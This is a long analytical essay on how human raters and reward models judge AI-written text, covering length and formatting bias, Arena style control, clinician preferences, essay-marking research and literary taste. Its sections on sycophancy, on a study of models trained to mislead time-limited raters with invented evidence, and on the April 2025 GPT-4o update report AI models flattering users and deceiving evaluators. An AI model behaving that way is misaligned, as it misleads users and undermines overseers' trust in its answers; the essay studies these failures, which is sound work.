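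| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation | Quality it was meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the strongest link to ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. Its effect was modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in one conversation. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6%, adding the five features the survey did not ask about instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%.

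The unasked features therefore did at least as well as the text measures, but the comparison was unfair because most of the text measures were poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match), while length had a stronger relation (0.09). Such a count can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so the result doesn't mean that participants cared more about length than about truth.

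Participants may have seen length as a sign of substance. They thought longer answers were more informative and covered more viewpoints, and length had a larger effect on ratings when the topic was controversial. In the lens model's terms, length was a cue for those qualities. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of how factual or balanced the answers were, so it is unknown whether length was a good cue.

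#### Evidence for a real taste for length

These answers were very short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. A person can read that in about 15 seconds, so participants had little need to judge by length at a glance. Software limits had cut off 12.9% of the answers in mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues used software to analyse participants' written comments, and it detected requests for more detail in at least one conversation from 24% of participants, against 7% who asked for something shorter. Many participants apparently wanted more text than they got, so a preference for longer answers in 2023 may not carry over to models that now write hundreds of words unprompted.

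People's comments also predicted their ratings. For each standard deviation further a person leaned towards asking for shorter answers in other conversations, the effect of length on their ratings was 0.78 points lower. This is much easier to explain if people differ in taste and know it than if everybody uses length as an unconscious shortcut.

The estimated weight on length varied widely between people. On a scale adjusted for how much each person's ratings varied, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. Identifying those participants would be difficult, however, because six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weight reliably. Weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02.

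#### Two answers from the same model

In later turns, participants rated two answers that the same model had written to the same message. This removes differences in model quality, one of the main confounders in ranking data. Participants still rated longer answers higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. This figure isn't directly comparable with 5.56, because it comes from a different stage of the conversation. Better models writing more therefore can't fully explain the link with length, although a longer answer by the same model can still contain more useful information.

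Participants' stated reasons would not have revealed any of this. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer performed on that quality, and had almost no relation to its measured length. Length wasn't on the list, so nobody could have named it there. A developer who relies on such forms won't find out whether raters reward length.

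### Clinicians' choices

Medical answers can be correct or dangerous in ways that short stories can't, so it is easier to compare raters' preferences with the quality of the answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians on the MOOVE platform. The clinicians chose between anonymous answers to clinical questions and scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy.

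The answers that clinicians preferred were longer, and the models they liked best were not the safest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B ranked first for preference, but 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were negative, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A negative score means that a clinician saw a meaningful problem. The models did not all answer the same questions, though, so GPT-OSS may have had harder ones.

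Individual choices are a better test because the same clinician scored both answers to the same question. Full scores are available for about 5,160 comparisons. The shares in the table were calculated from the rates that Elhassan and colleagues published.

| Clinician's score for the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than for the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
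| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time when safety scores differed, and the more accurate one 97% of the time when accuracy scores differed. That is much better than the paper's title suggests, though a halo effect may have inflated the agreement. They emphasise that in 46% of comparisons the chosen answer was no safer than the other, but in most of those the two answers were equally safe, so clinicians had to choose on other grounds.

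The researchers also tested how well different groups of features predicted the choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.551, and "surface" features scored slightly higher, at 0.588. Hardly any of the clinicians' preferences depended on whether an answer refused or told the user to seek help.

The label "surface" is misleading because the group includes clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a treatment plan is complete, and an incomplete one can harm a patient. The surface group also overlaps heavily with safety and accuracy. All the features together scored 0.731, only 0.18 more than safety and accuracy alone and 0.14 more than the surface group alone.

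In this study, about 50% of long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23% of short ones. Both figures are higher than the failure rate Elhassan and colleagues list for any single model, so they must have counted failures differently here. Longer case descriptions also led to more failures, so difficult cases could be producing both the longer answers and the failures.

### When length is part of quality

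All these studies use answers as models wrote them, and the length of those answers was never independent of their content. When Li and colleagues introduced style control, they described their analysis as observational and warned of "possible unobserved confounders such as positive correlation between length and substantive quality".

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.30 in log-odds, so that it wins 57% of their comparisons, and its answers are one standard deviation longer on average. Style control subtracts about 0.25 for length, which reduces A's lead to 0.05, or a 51% win rate. This adjustment is right if voters simply overrate long texts. But if A's answers are longer because they explain more, and voters like the explanations, the 57% reflects real quality and style control wrongly removes about 43 Elo points. If half the length effect is bias and half is substance, A should win about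 54%. The votes are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which adjustment is right.

Arena's score with style control is therefore best treated as a prediction of how voters would choose if answers matched in length and formatting, not as an estimate of quality with the bias removed. A model whose position changes a lot under style control, as Grok-2-mini's did, is worth examining further, but the change doesn't show whether its extra words were padding.

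Li and colleagues hoped to settle the question with randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 lists no such trial, though the site could have run one without listing it. To run one, Arena could ask models for a long and a short version of an answer with the same content and show each voter one at random.

Style control can also remove too little, because it corrects only for the features it counts. Neither Arena's original four features nor the later additions include figures of speech. If voters choose a story for phrases like "whispering shadows", the model's score still includes the full benefit of those phrases.

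## What happens to models trained on these preferences

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted. Bias is harder to correct when developers use the same votes to train a reward model, and then use that reward model to train a language model. Either stage can weaken, preserve or strengthen the raters' bias, and can also introduce a bias that no rater had.

### Reward models compared with people

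Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour the same features as people. They chose five that chatbots often overdo: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to make two versions of each answer, one that exaggerated the feature and one that did not.

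Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were Prolific workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI tasks. They earned $1 for about four minutes' work, could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. Each worker judged at most three pairs per feature, so they had little time to get tired or fall into a routine. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those answers themselves. Their verdicts are weaker evidence because they knew what they were testing.

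Four public reward models then scored the same pairs. On average, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

That figure makes the reward models look worse than they are, because the human verdicts were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among three raters by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Raters choosing at random between two options would average 0.75. The actual raters averaged 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, although they could also choose a tie, which makes the comparison inexact. Even a reward model that predicted average preferences perfectly would often disagree with such noisy majorities.

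It is safer to compare how often each side chose the exaggerated version overall.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models matched people's strong liking for lists, but they favoured padding, which most people rejected. A reward model can therefore favour a feature more than people do, and some of a chatbot's stylistic excesses may not come from the raters. Using chatbots as judges instead of reward models did not solve the problem, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

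The training data probably explains part of this. All four reward models learned from the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary text, jargon often accompanies real knowledge, so people may have been rewarding the knowledge, but a reward model learns whatever predicts the winner. When the researchers added jargon without adding knowledge, most people chose the answer without it, while the reward models still chose the one with jargon almost half the time. In the lens model's terms, they kept using a cue that had lost its ecological validity.

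Longer answers tend to win Arena's votes, but people rejected the padded versions about two times in three, which suggests that Arena's voters aren't simply rewarding length. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 89 pairs and the padding changed more than the length. In the paper's illustration, a ten-word sentence about exercise grows to 41 words and "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", so raters may have been objecting to pompous wording. They also had to justify their choices, which Arena's voters don't have to do.

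### Attempts to correct the reward models

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

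| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the one for vagueness depends on the researchers' own verdicts. The method penalises every feature whether or not people like it, so it made the reward models favour lists less than people do. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

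*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a correction that could respect such differences in taste. During training, the method adds a separate term for a chosen feature, with its own weight for each rater, and it drops the term when the model is in use. But the developer has to name the feature in advance.

### Bias from a few hundred pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. The researchers took a large dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest was close to neutral about lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with one of these features always beat the same answer without it, and tested each new reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in that feature.

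| Biased pairs added | Chose the version with a list | Chose the version with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% was no more than about 500.

The planted pairs all favoured the same format and differed in nothing else, and the cleaned dataset contained no lists to contradict them. Careless raters produce a much weaker signal, mixed with every other difference between two answers, so one careless rater in a hundred may not be enough to distort a company's reward model.

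The percentages show how often a reward model prefers a list, not how strongly. A reward model gives each text a fixed score, so if a list adds 0.01 to the score and everything else is equal, the model prefers the list every time. People with the same slight preference would split almost evenly. A reward model can therefore look far more biased than its raters because it is more consistent. Consistency can't explain the result for padding, though, because there the reward models and the people had opposite preferences.

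Even a small bonus can matter once a language model trains against it, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 in several ways, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected texts. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while in "online" DPO the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to judge. Every version of training made bold type and lists more common, even with the reward model that had no planted bias. Online training increased them most, and its first round, with 20,000 prompts, had as much effect as fixed training with 60,000.

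Deleting the suspect data was a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model's score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4. The team did better by splitting the reward into one part for quality and one for formatting, then discarding the formatting part. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while the score on difficult comparisons rose slightly, to 72.8.

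Correcting one bias can worsen another. One public reward model chose lists 68.5% of the time before its developers retrained it to remove several other biases, and 84% of the time afterward.

### The preference for typical text

Readers may also favour text because it is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and blame it for the sameness of chatbots' output. For example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may say each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

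The paper measured how typical an answer is by the average probability that a base model assigns to each successive token. It then compared the helpfulness ratings in 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59% chance. The paper also reports an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points for a change of two standard deviations, from one below the average to one above.

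Some of this probably reflects the quality of the text rather than bias, because base models also assign low probabilities to garbled or rambling text, which deserves a low mark for helpfulness even if its facts are right. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on raters' preference for familiar text. The link between probability and preference was also weaker in a dataset of summaries that people had compared, where five base models gave the preferred summary the higher probability only 52% to 56% of the time.

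*Verbalized Sampling* derives what such a bias would do under ideal training. Among texts that are equally good,

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/λ

Here α is the weight raters give to typicality, and λ is again the penalty weight. Suppose a model knows two equally good jokes and tells them 60% and 40% of the time. Training raises the first joke's share to 69% if γ is 2 and to 88% if γ is 5.

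The paper's estimates of α, 0.57 to 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they come from the average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, the matching α would be about 200 times smaller. The measured odds are easier to apply. Odds of 1.42 correspond to about 0.35 more reward. If a model wrote two kinds of answer equally often and one had this advantage, ideal training with λ at 0.1 would raise the favored kind's share from 50% to 97%.

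Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, does not easily explain the striking images that critics complain about. A base model should assign a low probability to an unexpected pairing such as "hydrogen jukebox", so the bias ought to remove it. The bias could better explain why models so often repeat stock images such as shadows, echoes and whispers, though not why models attach these images to such odd objects.

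Models trained on these preferences keep some of their variety. When researchers asked chatbots for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For stories, a diversity score rose from 22.2 to 34.7, while the average quality score given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 59.3 to 56.5.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Earlier research on this question mostly concerned truth rather than style. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that are long obsolete. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how each feature affected crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer they chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage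 points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions. For each, a language model wrote one answer that convincingly endorsed the mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers compared each pair, without the internet or any other way to check facts. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. More time would not have helped them much, because people who can't look anything up have to judge by how convincing an answer sounds. The experiment is therefore evidence about missing knowledge more than about haste.

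The reward model behind Claude 2 usually chose the explained correction too, though on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model chose the sycophantic answer 95% of the time. The bare correction was just as true, so the reward model was evidently responding to the fuller argument.

Optimising against this reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured, among other things, how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It did so less often when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but more often during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so training on preferences can't have been its only source.

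In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model built from Arena votes to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so the raters could only search them for evidence.

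After training, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after training. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible, including economic statistics that one rater cited as a reason to agree. In a similar experiment with computer programs and a ten-minute limit, the rate of false approvals rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

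Later scrutiny has undermined much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the original study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claim. The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. It is still some evidence about raters because, regardless of how the model learned to write its arguments, people with three minutes and a monetary bonus for being right accepted most of its wrong answers.

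### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real case involved ordinary users rather than paid raters. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings had probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

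Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

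Experts in this episode disliked a style that ordinary users rewarded, which resembles the gap between trained and general readers. But this doesn't show that the users took a shortcut, since a person may genuinely enjoy a flattering reply and still not want a flattering assistant every day. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about overexposure.

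OpenAI described its explanation of the model's flattery as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with personality and behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Style that raters may not have chosen

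More recent research confirms that a recognisable style appears after the base stage. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their finished versions the same human-written openings, including the beginnings of stories, and kept only continuations of similar length. The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. This is strong evidence that models didn't simply absorb the style from the web. But, like the earlier study of grammar and rhetoric, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of imitating example answers.

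*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that both preference training and repeated stories in the training data could make a model's fiction less varied. In one study, a model's output stayed varied while it learned from examples and narrowed only when preference training began. This supports preference training as a cause, although the study tested factual questions rather than fiction. In another, researchers traced a stock story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. A model trained on thousands of such stories may write more of them regardless of what its raters prefer.

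Even the preferences used for training may not come from people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that GPT-4-class models judged the answers in two widely used open datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, while people judged those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the labels in Skywork, the dataset used to train the reward models that scored padded answers higher, as "hybrid". AI judges' preferences can also differ from people's. In the data that *From Lists to Emojis* examined, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer than those it rejected, compared with 20% for Arena's human voters. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, while the voters did not. The two sets of answers came from different models and prompts, so the length differences are only roughly comparable.

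A model can learn surface features from preference pairs even if no judge preferred those features. Developers often build pairs by treating a stronger model's answer as the winner and a weaker model's as the loser. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether marks such as bold type were enough to tell two such models apart. A simple classifier scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on pairs like these could learn the stronger model's formatting instead of whatever makes its answers better. The researchers think this happened in their own experiments, but they did not remove the formatting to check.

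Reward models may also favour the style of models they have seen before. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that resemblance to a particular model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% with some models.

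## Measuring the quality of writing

Researchers can call a preference biased only if they have a standard to compare it with. That standard can be the truth for a factual answer, but for a story it has to come from readers, who disagree. Examination boards faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because they had to mark essays fairly.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students to see how educated people grade without outside control. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between pairs of readers was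 0.31.

The spread of grades makes the readers' disagreement look larger than it is, because a few of 53 readers will always give extreme grades. If the grades had a standard deviation of two points, the readers would typically spread over about eight grades on each paper if their grades correlated at 0.31, and still over about six if they correlated at 0.7.

The correlation is more informative. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, the average of two such readers has a reliability of only 0.47, compared with 0.80 for nine readers and 0.96 for all 53. A second panel of 53 similar readers would therefore rank the papers in nearly the same order, even though any two of its members would often disagree.

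Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, they found substantial agreement about merit, plus five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences. Teachers of writing generally know these schools as ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so no profession formed a group of its own.

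A single round of grading can't separate a reader's taste from carelessness. A lawyer's lifelong dislike of adjectives and the same lawyer's careless grading on a bad afternoon both count as variation peculiar to one reader. Only a second round of grading, by the same people on the same papers, could tell them apart.

Torgerson and Green's earlier, smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), was more reassuring. It found considerable agreement among the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays, with three weak groupings that might have been due to chance. How much readers agree evidently depends on who they are and what they read, so neither study gives a general figure for agreement about writing.

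### Length in essay marks

Critics of essay marking long ago charged that markers read hastily and superficially and let their first impressions decide the mark, a view described in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions* (Gardiner, 2004). Critics of AI fiction now make the same charge.

Length is the easiest cue to test. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw counted the words in 2,820 essays from the SAT, the American college admissions test, which added a 25-minute essay in 2005. Word count correlated with the score at 0.62 and explained 39% of its variation. Perelman, a critic of the test, had said that a marker who went by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

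Kobrin and colleagues worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, and they defended the scores. They argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that the marking scheme rewards development. They also pointed to a 220-word essay that earned 11 points out of 12, when the average essay had 290 words, but a single exception is weak evidence about the general tendency. They have better evidence in the correlation of 0.42 between essay length and students' scores on the SAT's writing section as a whole, although the essay counts towards those scores.

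One of their measures, whether an essay reaches the second page, is closer to a pure surface feature, because a marker can see it without reading a word. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, and those that didn't averaged 5.3. When the researchers held word count equal, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. This remaining gap looks like a shortcut, since large handwriting can carry an essay onto the second page. However, the adjustment assumes that every extra word adds the same amount to a score. If the first 200 words add more than the next 200, part of the 0.7 points is still an effect of length.

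Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tested whether markers overvalue length. They first analysed 2,389 English essays by school students in Germany and Switzerland, which highly experienced raters had marked. Longer essays scored higher even among students who did equally well on English reading and listening tests. That could be bias, but the students who wrote more may also have been better at building an argument, which those tests don't measure.

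In one experiment, 84 trainee teachers marked essays on the same scale that professional raters had used. The essays were selected so that their length was unrelated to the professionals' scores. The trainees gave less credit for length than the professionals had.

The trainees gave length less weight than the professionals did. The professionals' marks rose with length, and if they marked long essays too generously, the trainees were the fairer judges. The experiment can measure the difference between the two groups, but it can't show which group was right.

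Two earlier studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues review also count against the idea that only careless or inexperienced readers reward length. In those studies, experienced markers' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. In the lens model's terms, experience may have taught these markers that length is a good cue, or just a shared habit of treating it as one.

Other studies in the same review suggest that the answer depends on the feature. In one, ratings of primary-school texts rose with length for content and overall quality (both 0.62) but hardly at all for correct grammar and spelling (0.09). If length had created a halo effect, it should have raised all three ratings. In another, trainee teachers marked essays down for errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, which was clearly a mistake because they had been told to grade only content.

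### Agreement and validity

Examination boards train markers until they agree, and AI companies filter their labels for agreement. Both practices make marks more consistent but not more valid, and marks for writing can easily be consistent without being valid.

Raters who always choose the longer story agree perfectly, however often the shorter one is better. Careful readers can have the opposite problem.

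Suppose three careful readers judge 100 pairs of stories. One cares most about plot, one about voice and one about humour, and each reliably picks the story that is better on that quality. If the three qualities are unrelated in these stories, any two readers will agree on about half the pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0. A quality check based on agreement would reject these readers and keep the raters who judge by length, even though each of the three reported their own preferences accurately.

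A majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. Each reader will be outvoted on about 25 of the 100 pairs, so a model trained on the majority's choices will learn a set of preferences that none of the three readers holds.

Asking the same raters again a month later helps distinguish settled taste from random choice, because a reader who chose at random will often choose differently, while a reader with a settled taste mostly won't. It can't distinguish taste from a shortcut, since raters who simply pick the longer story will also repeat their choices. For that, researchers need other evidence, such as a fact that raters should have noticed or a second judgement after closer reading.

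### The unit of judgement

A standard for writing also has to specify how much writing people judge at once. Most preference labels come from a single comparison of two fairly short texts. Raters can't tell from such a comparison that a model uses the same image in every story, as DeepSeek-R1 did with shadows and echoes.

Suppose two models write equally good stories, but one always includes a whispering shadow. The first time readers see this device, it adds 0.5 to the story's score in the Bradley-Terry model. The effect falls by 0.1 with each further story, so it is zero at the sixth and negative after that.

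| Stories with the device that the reader has already seen | Value of the device | Chance that the story with the device wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 19 | −1.4 | 20% |

Suppose a developer shows each of the 20 pairs to a different large group of newcomers, so that nobody sees more than one pair. For every pair, about 62% of the group will choose the story with the device. But one person who reads all 20 pairs will choose the story with the device only about eight times. The results differ even though the texts are the same and nobody has misjudged anything.

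The rate at which readers tire of a device is invented, and they tire of some devices more slowly than others. Paid raters may also have tired of a device before they reach a given pair, in which case they would already be marking it down. But datasets of separate votes don't usually record what each rater had read before.

A short passage may not represent a long work. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare published translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a team of AI agents. For each of 15 novels, two people read about the first 8,000 words of both versions and said which they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the two versions again in passages of about 300 words.

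| | Passages of about 300 words | Whole excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the human translation | 522 of 772 (68%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Both readers of a book chose the same version | 64% of passages | 6 of 15 books (40%) |

With only 15 books, the lower agreement on whole excerpts could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't prove that people agree less about long texts. The readers' comments are more suggestive. Readers most often praised natural wording or a word that suited the scene when they preferred an AI passage, but talked about enjoyment and being drawn into the story when they preferred a whole AI excerpt.

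The AI translations were also less even. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, compared with 12% of the human ones. In 13 of the 15 books, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the AI version than in the human one. A developer who tests one passage from such a book could easily pick an unusually good or bad one. The passage comparisons differed somewhat from ordinary preference labels because these readers already knew both versions of the story.

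### How much readers differ

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of individual readers' choices between pieces of creative writing discussed here. Sixty people each compared 100 pairs of 150-word snippets from old and modern novels, poems, workshop stories and an online writing forum. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, at least one snippet was by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed little. Their average kappa was 0.14, about as low as that of the general readers who compared human and AI imitations of famous authors.

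These readers probably didn't rush much. The task took two to five hours, or 72 seconds to three minutes per pair of snippets if we ignore the survey at the start. Reading both snippets takes about 75 seconds at 240 words a minute.

Even so, the snippets that a majority of them chose tended to have more vivid sensory imagery, suspense and themes of identity, and, to a lesser degree, more metaphors. This is some evidence that people like vivid prose even when they have time to read it. But a language model rated the snippets for these qualities, and the preference for imagery may really be a preference for something else. Only six of the 60 people preferred human snippets to AI ones overall, so if the AI snippets were more vivid and also better in some other way, both qualities would have predicted which snippets people chose.

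Chung and colleagues also tested whether readers have individual tastes that a model can learn. A model trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices 75.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a model trained on majority choices and predicting the majority. On its face, this gap is strong evidence for lasting personal taste.

Much of the gap may come from the way they scored the models. They tested each personal model on about ten choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. A model that guessed at random, independently in each round, would average about 74% under this rule. The majority model had test sets of about 200 pairs, where the same rule would raise the average for guessing to only about 55%. A real model makes similar predictions from one round to the next, so the true inflation is smaller than these figures imply. However, a simpler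 kind of personal model, which they did not select in this way, was right only about 62% of the time.

Even that 62% does not all reflect personal taste. Another of their methods, trained on other people's choices, predicted a new person's choices from a questionnaire about reading habits. It was right 63% of the time without using any of that person's own choices.

In the PRISM data on chatbot answers, Chen and colleagues found that information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11. PRISM has a median of only six conversations per person, which may be too few to reveal tastes that would show up over 100 choices. The two datasets show that readers disagree a great deal, but not how much of the disagreement comes from lasting taste.

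#### Two kinds of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for groups of readers rather than individual tastes. They combined five earlier datasets, which together contained 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and reported how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
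| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 different models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The differences in the last column may not be an effect of expertise, because the more expert readers also read more accomplished human authors. Business students might have preferred *The New Yorker* too. The AI models are all far behind current ones, so the percentages are useful only for comparing readers.

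To compare readers, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every story by computer, trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices, and recorded which features mattered most to the prediction. The readers fell into two groups, although the researchers used no information about expertise to form them. For one group, mostly ordinary readers, the important features included sentence length, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. For the other, mostly experts, they included the range of topics, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and changes in emotional tone.

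The researchers call the first group "surface-focused" and the second "holistic". These names overstate the difference, because a computer measured all of the features from the text alone, and sentence rhythm is as much a surface feature as sentence length. The groups may also partly reflect which stories people read, since 68 of the 101 readers come from a single dataset. The literature students split between the two groups even though all the stories they judged came from one prompt, which fits the researchers' view that the division depends on the reader. However, each student read only some of the stories, so differences between the stories may still explain part of the split.

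### A benchmark for taste

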